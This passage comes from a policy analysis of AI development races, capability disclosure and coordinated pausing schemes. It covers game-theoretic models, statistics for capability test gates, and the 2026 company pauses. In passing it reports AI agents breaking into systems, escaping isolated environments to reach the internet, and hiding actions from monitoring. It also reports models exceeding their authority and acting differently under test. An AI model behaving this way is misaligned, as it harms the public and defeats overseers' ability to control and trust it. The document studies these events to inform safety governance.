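Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations that fit the model, so the cases do not test it. The missile race also followed a false claim, which makes it better evidence for verified disclosure than for disclosure in general.

Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain of what building a bomb would take, and the United States put speed ahead of safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and that private knowledge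 is safer near the end. If AI developers are getting better at predicting how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce, they may be approaching the stage at which public knowledge does harm.

In an extension of the model, the losing state's work can also cause a disaster. Risk then rises regardless of what the states know about each other, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI developers seem to be in this position, since a company can cause harm with a model that never leads in any area.

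### What disclosure does for an agreement

In both models, each side chooses its precautions once. Nobody can make a promise, check whether a rival has kept one, or respond to a breach. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can then make its conduct depend on the other's.

An extension of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, L, until they are deployed. Both firms initially pace along the safety threshold, and each will race forever once it sees that the other has sped up. A firm that cheats therefore races alone for L units of time and builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

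A firm that is considering this compares the value of cheating, B(L), with the value of continuing to pace, which is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the value of cheating is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, a is r − α + βg + λ, and b is r − α + β + λ. The first part covers the time before the rival finds out, and the second covers the race that follows.

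The figures here come from putting the values of the earlier worked example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5) into Fudenberg and Koh's formula, because their paper does not work out a numerical case. Pacing is then worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, so the firm keeps its word, but 0.410 with a lag of 1, so the firm cheats. The two options are equal at a lag of about 0.61, by which time a firm that cheats has built a lead of about 0.30 units. In the race that follows, that lead makes its profits about 36% higher than they would be in an even race.

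| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: the firms race even if they see everything |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Disclosure matters only at intermediate hazards. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer a race to joint pacing, so neither needs to deceive the other. When it is 1 or more, going above the threshold is so dangerous that a firm would rather pace even if nobody could see it cheat. In between, a disclosure rule that cuts the lag from 0.5 to 0.1 can make an agreement possible at hazards of 0.7 and 0.8, where it would otherwise fail.

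These lags do not convert into months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes a discount rate of 3% a year, so a rate of 3 per unit of time would make one unit last a century, which is plainly the wrong scale for AI. The usable result is that the tolerable lag grows with the danger. Short lags do not guarantee restraint, since two firms that expect each other to race will do so at every lag in this model.

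Another limitation is that the lag delays profits, danger and visibility together, so the analysis assumes that a hidden model harms nobody until its developer deploys it. In practice, a developer's secret work can endanger others before they know it exists, as when agents running on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by giving an outside assessor lasting access to the company (an "embedded evaluator").

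### How quickly news has to travel

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." A developer in that position needs its rivals to notice its pause soon enough to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Advancing creates the danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. When one firm stops, the other keeps advancing until it finds out, which happens after a random delay.

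In their numerical example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time and firms discount the future at 0.1. As multiples of a firm's current profit rate, the outcomes have these values:

| Outcome | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival finds out after 1 unit on average | 4.68 |
| Both race until catastrophe | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and the rival never finds out | 0.74 |

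Stopping first is better for a firm than racing as long as the average delay before the rival hears of it is below 15 units. This requirement is lenient because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. Even at a delay of 15, when the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a catastrophe, the firm is as willing to stop as to race. Both firms always stop eventually if the delay is shorter than this, but if it is longer, they may either stop or race until the catastrophe comes.

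Each firm would still rather stop second, because the firm that stops first freezes its capability while its rival gets further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms wait less for each other to stop as news arrives faster. When news is fast enough, they go past the point where they would stop under full visibility by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay in news.

Faster news can do harm when the firms do not trust each other. Suppose, in the same example, that both firms are willing to stop, but each sees only an 8% chance that its rival is. The average delay then affects them as follows:

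- If the delay is above about 2.3 units, they can agree to stop on the same date. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long, so each is prepared to stop without it.
- If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof becomes the better choice. Each firm waits for the other, neither stops, and catastrophe is certain.
- If the delay is below 0.56 units, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will respond quickly.

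A modest improvement in transparency can therefore be worse than none. By the paper's formulas, this happens only when each firm puts the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, a race cannot be ruled out however fast news travels. The figures depend on the example, but a designer who expects very little trust between developers should be wary of a disclosure scheme that is only slightly faster than what they already have.

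A delay that is acceptable when an agreement begins may become too long later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, considers restraint between two leading AI countries. Each can hold back only while it would still have time to act on a secret advance by the other, and that time shrinks. In one example, the leading country has 12 months to respond, and voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response would make cooperation last longer.

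### Publishing the research itself

Developers could also disclose the methods behind their models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the extreme case, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once and the labs all work from a shared frontier.

Full publication lowers each lab's hurdle for a month of delay from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. It ends the contest for the prize, since no lab can arrive before the others, and it makes each lab account for the danger to its rivals. With three labs, each lab's research contributes a third of the shared progress and a third of the danger that comes with it. Each lab therefore weighs the danger from the whole industry's research against its own gain from arriving sooner, as if one owner ran all three. On average, labs then do no more capability research than they would under the common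 rule.

Gan presents this as a benchmark and gives several reasons why real publication would fall short of it. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it delays. In the baseline, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so holding back findings for three months would improve those odds by about a quarter. Labs would also have a reason to keep their best work out of the shared pool, and the arrangement is not self-enforcing. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The hazard it models is loss of control over AI, so it also omits criminals who might use the published methods.

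The result gives little support to ordinary capability disclosure. A developer that publishes a test score shows its rivals how far behind they are but does not help them catch up, so the contest for the prize continues. Gan also treats monitoring of how much computing power labs use for safety as a separate policy, because such monitoring makes no findings public.

### News about position and news about danger

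The two sides of the dispute mostly study the same kind of information, a rival's position in the race, but under different conditions. Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues study races without an agreement, where a close rival is a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that have something to lose if a rival catches them speeding up. This suggests that knowing a rival's position tends to intensify a race when there is no agreement and helps enforce an agreement when there is one.

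The rule has exceptions. When rivals have no agreement, learning their relative positions can calm the race if they turn out to be far apart or if luck plays a large part in who wins. The same information can also cause an existing agreement to break down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is far enough ahead would rather race than wait for its rival, so a leader that learns its lead is larger than it thought may leave the agreement.

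By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a wide lead makes the leader safer. Their race has a finish line and one winner, so a leader can spend its spare lead on precautions and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and profits depend on the lead at every moment, so a firm that gives up its lead loses money. Armstrong and colleagues' model deserves more weight if one AI system is likely to be decisive, and Fudenberg and Koh's does if commercial competition is likely to continue.

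News about how dangerous the technology is works differently, because it changes what a developer expects to lose by racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard makes firms that can see each other stop sooner. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 per unit of its own capability and the hazard grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. By the paper's formula, the firms stop after 2.29 units of time if the hazard starts at 0.2, and after 0.56 if it starts at 0.4.

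Evidence of danger can also make up for slow monitoring. In the table of lags, increasing the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.61. Conversely, an agreement with a lag of 0.4 would hold while both firms believed the hazard was 0.9, but it would fail if new tests convinced them that it was 0.7. The firms might be right to go faster by their own accounting, which leaves out the harm to everyone else.

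These calculations assume that people respond to danger as the models predict. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment did not, though the danger in that game was not shared.

A single test result often reveals both how dangerous a model is and where its developer stands in the race. If a developer reports that its new model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn that such models are dangerous and that the developer has one. Reporting only that the model has crossed an agreed threshold reveals less about the developer's lead than publishing a full score, but it also gives a sceptical rival less reason to believe in the danger.

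## Setting up a pause triggered by dangerous-capability tests

Developers who agree on a danger threshold can use it to decide when to stop, as well as what to report. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, in which a dangerous result at one company stops work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
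2. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

A model fails a test by showing the dangerous ability, for instance by breaking into a network. Unlike a general moratorium, the pause starts only when a model fails, and each new failure triggers another. Alaga and Schuett had no real pauses to study in 2023, so they relied on plausible arguments that developers would stop enlarging a model that was already dangerous and that safety researchers would gain time to study a real example of the danger. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

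### Who runs the scheme

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | One auditor for all developers | An outside auditor |
| How rivals hear of a failure | Published results | The developer tells them | The auditor tells them | The regulator tells them |
| Who enforces the pause | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The auditor | The regulator |
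| Who lets work resume | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. A pausing agreement is a contract, and in many countries it is hard to force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could continue its work and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. A pausing agreement also carries the most direct antitrust risk, because rivals make it with one another rather than each with an auditor or under a law.

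Alaga and Schuett favour the mutual auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every company. But auditing is profitable, so competitors are likely to enter the market, and a developer could then look for an auditor whose tests its models will pass. A client that loses money from a pause may also sue the auditor that ordered it. Alaga and Schuett would allow several auditors if a failure found by any of them paused every developer. They concede that the auditors would struggle to agree on a threshold, and that a lagging company might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

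In 2023 the paper identified only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. With Redwood Research, METR reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). To serve as a mutual auditor, METR would also need each company to promise to stop when the other's model fails.

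### What result trips the gate

Alaga and Schuett would test for abilities that include persuasion, hacking, designing biological weapons and carrying out long plans. They don't set the danger threshold, and they describe setting it as one of the hardest parts of the scheme. The threshold should be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not high enough to let dangerous models through.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show how uncertain a trigger can be. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. If finishing at least half the runs triggered a pause, only the later version would trigger it.

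But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, the share it would finish over a very large number of runs. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later one, so both ranges include 50%. By Fisher's exact test, if the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 37% of the time.

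A margin of error of ±m requires about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m² runs, where p is the true success rate. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is 81 runs if p is 30%, 97 if it is 50% and 93 if it is 60%. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many. The next table shows how often a gate set at a 50% success rate would close.

| True success rate | Chance of closing with 10 runs | Chance of closing with 100 runs |
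|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Below 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

With ten runs, the gate misses a model with a true rate of 60% about one time in six. A designer can make the gate more sensitive by requiring fewer successes to close it. If two successes in ten runs are enough, the gate catches a model with a true rate of 50% about 99% of the time, but it also stops a model with a true rate of 20% about 62% of the time.

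Testing in two stages would avoid much of this. Two successes in ten runs would trigger a short hold and a further 100 runs, and the full pause would begin only if the model succeeded in at least 42 of those 100. A model with a true success rate of 50% would still trigger the full pause about 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 20% would almost never do so. The second stage would add a few days' delay and a lot of testing.

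Requiring success in half of all runs may also set the threshold too high, because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. To be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is below 10%, the parties need at least 29 runs with no successes.

More runs on one simulated network do not show how a model would perform against real ones. Imprecise measurement need not rule out a threshold. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the yield of nuclear tests, even though each side could only estimate the other's yields from afar. But the parties have to agree in advance on the number of runs and how to treat borderline results, because once a result is in, each company will know which interpretation suits it.

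Tests also stop measuring increases in danger once models reach the top score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so a more dangerous model could not score higher. A gate based on ExploitBench would close for every model at least that capable, and the parties would be left arguing about safeguards. They therefore need a rule for introducing harder tests before models reach the top score on the old ones.

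Developers might also train models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping test questions and some of the methods secret, and using long tests that involve people. Some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a safe result is weaker evidence than a dangerous one. The tested model must also be the one the company goes on to use. The version of GPT-4 that its auditors saw differed from the one OpenAI released.

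### What stops, and at which companies

At the company whose model failed, Alaga and Schuett would stop four activities:

- training the model and similar ones, including later fine-tuning
- releasing any of these models
- giving customers full access to similar models already on sale
- publishing related research that could help others build the same ability.

They are less sure whether the company should also stop the research. Restricting products that people already pay for is likely to be the most painful of these measures, and it is impossible with open-weight models. They therefore propose that each participant offer frontier models only through an interface it controls.

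The fourth step isolates the model that failed, but the list has no separate entry for a company's own use of its models. A developer could halt training and still use a similar model to prepare the next run. A rule written today should also cover internal use of similar models, at least for capability research.

Rivals would have to stop work on models "similar" to the one that failed. Similarity could depend on architecture, size, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett leave the choice open. Companies keep much of this information secret from one another, so a designer needs a rule that is easier to apply. There are at least three options:

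- Every participant stops frontier training. This is simple and keeps the companies in the same order, but it also halts models that are nowhere near dangerous.
- Participants stop only models trained with at least as much computing power as the one that failed. This requires reliable figures and misses models that reach the same ability with less.
- Every participant runs the same test and stops only if its own model reaches the threshold. This targets the ability itself, but a laggard can keep training until it gets there.

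Testing everyone is close to the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a laggard adds no danger by catching up. It also shares that strategy's weakness, since a leader two months ahead would lose its whole lead in a two-month pause. That leader might refuse to join, or might avoid tests it expects its model to fail.

### What lets work resume

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the bar for resuming should be higher than the bar for stopping, with wider and more demanding tests. A higher bar makes sense because an unchanged model can pass a retest by chance. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50% on a dangerous-capability test, and its developer may resume as soon as it succeeds in fewer than half of ten new runs. The unchanged model has a 38% chance of passing the first retest and a 76% chance of passing at least one of three. The rule should therefore count all the runs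 together, or allow a retest only after the developer has changed something.

Many models will still have the dangerous capability after the pause, but the safeguards around it will have changed. In these cases, resuming requires evidence that the safeguards work, and the strength of that evidence again depends on the number of trials. If a safeguard holds in all 50 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

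A test written after one accident may not cover the next. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model exceeds its authority when given a hard or impossible task. OpenAI reported that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. On 20 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI published those figures, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet.

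Who decides when the pause ends also matters. If each developer decides for itself, companies whose models did not fail will probably want to restart first. A joint vote would give every company a say over its rivals' business, and companies that are behind would have a reason to prolong the pause. An auditor or regulator avoids both problems, but it will need discretion because no fixed list of tests can cover every case.

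### Objections to coordinated pausing

One criticism that Alaga and Schuett answer is that their scheme would let China catch up. They reply that pauses would be short, that American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. The point about incentives is weaker now that Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. The reply about length still holds for a pause of a few weeks, but a series of pauses could use up the American lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November 2026 that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

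Another objection is that capabilities could jump when a pause ends. Developers limited to small models might spend the time finding better training methods, then apply them all at once when they return to large ones. Alaga and Schuett respond that a pause must slow capability research itself. This is hard because some safety techniques also make models more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's behaviour. They would restrict the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause and limit the capability gains it may produce.

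A leading company might also trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. The proposed remedies are transparent testing and protection for whistleblowers, but transparency conflicts with keeping the test questions secret, which stops developers from training models to pass. An auditor could reduce this conflict by keeping the questions secret but letting a second auditor repeat any test that triggers a pause.

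The scheme could also make people complacent, or lead them to ignore real warnings if pauses came too often. According to the paper, complacency is unlikely because few specialists expect any single measure to be enough. Frequent false alarms are a more serious problem because they burden every participant.

### Company frameworks as gates for one firm

Most leading developers already have a kind of gate in their safety frameworks, their policies for finding and handling severe risks. The company usually names a capability level and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches that level. If it cannot provide those safeguards, it should pause.

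*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 policies would have scored 54%. The grades measure written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

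Most companies used weak wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for major decisions like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company should have stopped.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the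 company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safety commitments when another developer is careless, makes sense for a company that expects its own restraint to achieve little. But it has the opposite effect of coordinated pausing, in which one developer's dangerous result makes the others stop. If every framework contains such a clause, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them.

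### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, although no agreement required it.

| Decision | What set it off | What stopped | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Yes; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
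| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions online by its agents | Some reinforcement learning | Unclear for some of the work |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about whether the model stayed within its authority | Public release | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
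| Anthropic, November | No incident; a decision to raise its standards | The first stage of training its next model | No; due to last until January 2027 at least |

Of these decisions, OpenAI's summer slowdown came closest to a dangerous-capability gate. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. The company required its strictest security for work on Astra and kept many jobs on hold until staff, who began with safety research, had moved them to safer systems.

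Even so, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after that conclusion. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that it was the company's first model at the Critical threshold. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test would have stopped training and release, and rivals would have stopped work on similar models. OpenAI responded to the rating by tightening the conditions for continuing. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

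Incidents prompted the other training pauses that year, apart from Anthropic's delay in November. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training after agents in its test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) pointed out that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. An incident is easier to recognise than a borderline test result, but a pause triggered by one may come after the model has already done harm.

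The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra did rest on the model's behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". That criterion concerns whether a model does as it is told, so a gate based only on dangerous abilities could have let the model through.

No rival had to stop in any of these cases, and the timing of the companies' announcements would have made it hard to stop together. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August, in the past tense. It restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's delay began in November, and the company announced it on 30 November, 13 days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies could take even longer to disclose incidents. In September, after an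 inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The companies sometimes took similar steps around the same time. Anthropic's summer pause became public two weeks after OpenAI's, though it followed Anthropic's own incidents. In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, and Anthropic had begun to restrict access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted a more deliberate approach, and in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) he called for tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

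In each case, the company that had stopped also decided when to restart. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The test was demanding, but OpenAI both ran it and judged the results. In their pilot review, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

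OpenAI has since moved towards a standing gate. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its models needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. Internal committees may examine these decisions. The reviews cover internal use, which Alaga and Schuett's list leaves out, but they bind only OpenAI.

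Anthropic's November delay is the longest training pause with a published length, and no accident forced it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. According to UNN, he said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January. UNN also reported that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones. Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its pledge to do so, but because the delay was voluntary, rivals have no assurance that it will pause next time.

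### What a gate costs

When a leading company pauses, its main loss is time in the lead. Epoch AI puts the median time at the top of the field at seven weeks. If rivals kept to their own release dates, a two-week delay would shorten a seven-week lead to five weeks, and a six-week delay would shorten it to one.

However, a pause in training need not delay release by the same amount. Before release, a developer also has to test the model, build products around it and prepare the computers that will serve customers. If training would have finished three weeks before the rest was ready, a two-week pause would not delay release. Staff can also use the pause to improve data and fix faults, which may make the later run faster. OpenAI released Astra only 16 days after announcing its summer pause, though outsiders cannot tell how much earlier it would otherwise have appeared.

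The delay can also be longer than the pause. OpenAI had to move work to more secure systems one job at a time, and its largest run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. OpenAI estimates that its new, permanent monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of models) being monitored. If a company has a fixed number of chips and inference is the bottleneck, a ten-week job takes twelve weeks with this monitoring, which adds as much time as the pause did.

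Chips lose value whether or not they are in use. For example, a developer that writes off $10 billion of chips over five years loses about $38 million a week, so leaving them all idle for two weeks would waste about $77 million. The real loss should be smaller, because the developer can use the chips for safety research or to serve customers. Alaga and Schuett pass on advice to plan such work in advance and not to promise release dates. They also expect lost revenue to matter, and think a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars.

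Meeting the conditions for a restart can be burdensome in other ways. According to InfoCom, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for one company acting alone. OpenAI found an easier method for training, giving its models a stored collection of web pages instead of access to the live internet.

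Commercial pressure also affects how long companies will wait. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the industry. UNN attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly.

False alarms also delay work, and a coordinated pause increases the delay because one developer's false alarm stops all of them. Suppose five developers each run four tests a year on safe models, and each test has a 5% chance of triggering the pause by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 64%, and the average is one. If each takes two weeks to clear, the five companies together lose an average of ten weeks of work a year. A quick second test would save much of that time.

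Each company still loses much less by pausing with its rivals than by pausing alone. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab loses about 1.3% of the value of its future if it alone delays for two weeks, but only about 0.1% if its rivals wait too. The size of this benefit depends on how many competitors take part, because a company outside the scheme gains on all the participants whenever a test triggers a pause, even if it was a false alarm.

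## Setting up disclosure of capabilities

Developers can stop work in response to a dangerous test result at another company only if they hear about it in time. In 2026 they usually heard late. OpenAI described its two-week summer pause after it had ended, and Google took about four months to disclose that Gemini had broken into three companies. To avoid such delays, the parties have to agree in advance on what a developer reveals, to whom and when.

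### What to reveal

| Information | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test scores | Whether a model can do a specific harmful thing | Depends on how hard the testers tried, and misses abilities nobody tested |
| Internal deployment | That staff or AI agents already use a model the public has not seen | Does not show how dangerous the model is |
| Computing power used in training | The size of a training run, even before there is a model to test | Misses gains from better methods |
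| Share of research done by AI | How far AI is speeding up its own development | Has no agreed definition |
| Incidents | What models have done outside their limits | Comes after the event, and only if the developer noticed |

Computing power is the easiest of these to write into a law, because developers can count it. The California and New York laws described below apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But a developer that doubled its training efficiency could use 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that once required 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the laws would not cover it. Computing power is therefore better for deciding who has to report than for judging how dangerous a model is. Test scores are closer to the information required for an evaluation gate, but disclosing them also reveals the most.

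### What a short notice teaches a rival

Suppose developers A and B have set a gate at 50 successes in 100 runs of a simulated network attack. B's best model succeeds 45 times. B knows nothing about A's new model, so it considers every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. A then sends B only the words "threshold crossed". B can now rule out every score below 50, and its best guess for A's score becomes 75, the midpoint of the remaining range.

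| | A's model scored 52 | A's model scored 95 |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead, as B estimates it from the notice | 30 points | 30 points |
| A's lead, as B learns it from the full results | 7 points | 50 points |

B cannot tell from the notice whether A is just ahead or far ahead, and B's estimate is wrong by at least 20 points in both cases. This uncertainty may be useful if the two have no agreement, but if they have agreed to pace their development, B may want to see the score to check that A is complying.

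Full results also contain much more than a score. They might list the steps at which runs failed, the computing power used for each attempt, and the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of the model. B could try those prompts on its own model the same day. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the precedent of telling language models to "think step by step", which greatly improved their performance on many tasks. The technique is useful for testers, but some developers have since built it into their products. The paper concerns rival states, but companies can copy a technique just as easily.

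B learns more from a series of notices than from a single one. If the gate has thresholds at 50, 70 and 90 successes and A crosses them in March, May and June, B can work out how fast A is improving. Developers that want to hide their position should agree on only a few thresholds.

### Who receives the information

Publication reaches the largest number of people who might object, including customers, journalists and independent researchers. It also reaches criminals and foreign rivals, so a developer will usually publish a summary that leaves out details that would help someone repeat an attack.

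A government office can receive those details in confidence. It can also compare reports from several companies, which no single developer can do. But the office becomes a valuable target for spies, and it needs staff who understand the reports.

A trusted intermediary is an outside body that sees each company's full results and tells the others only what the agreement allows. In the example, it would check A's 100 runs and send B the notice, so B would not have to take A's word for it. Competing banks once did something similar. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house inspected members rumoured to be in trouble, published its findings, and suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass. For AI companies, the paper suggests paying assessors from a pooled fund, so that no company pays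 the people who examine it.

Developers can also disclose capabilities directly to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member firms, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Companies have a shared interest in disclosing vulnerabilities, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, but disclosing a capability of concern is harder because the company reveals to competitors what its unreleased models can do. A coordinated pause would start from this kind of disclosure, but the agreement does not require any developer to pause.

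The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages similar exchanges. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions agreements between companies to share information about risks, and allows developers to draw on forecasts they have produced together. But competitors that discuss their future models risk breaking antitrust law.

### When to reveal it

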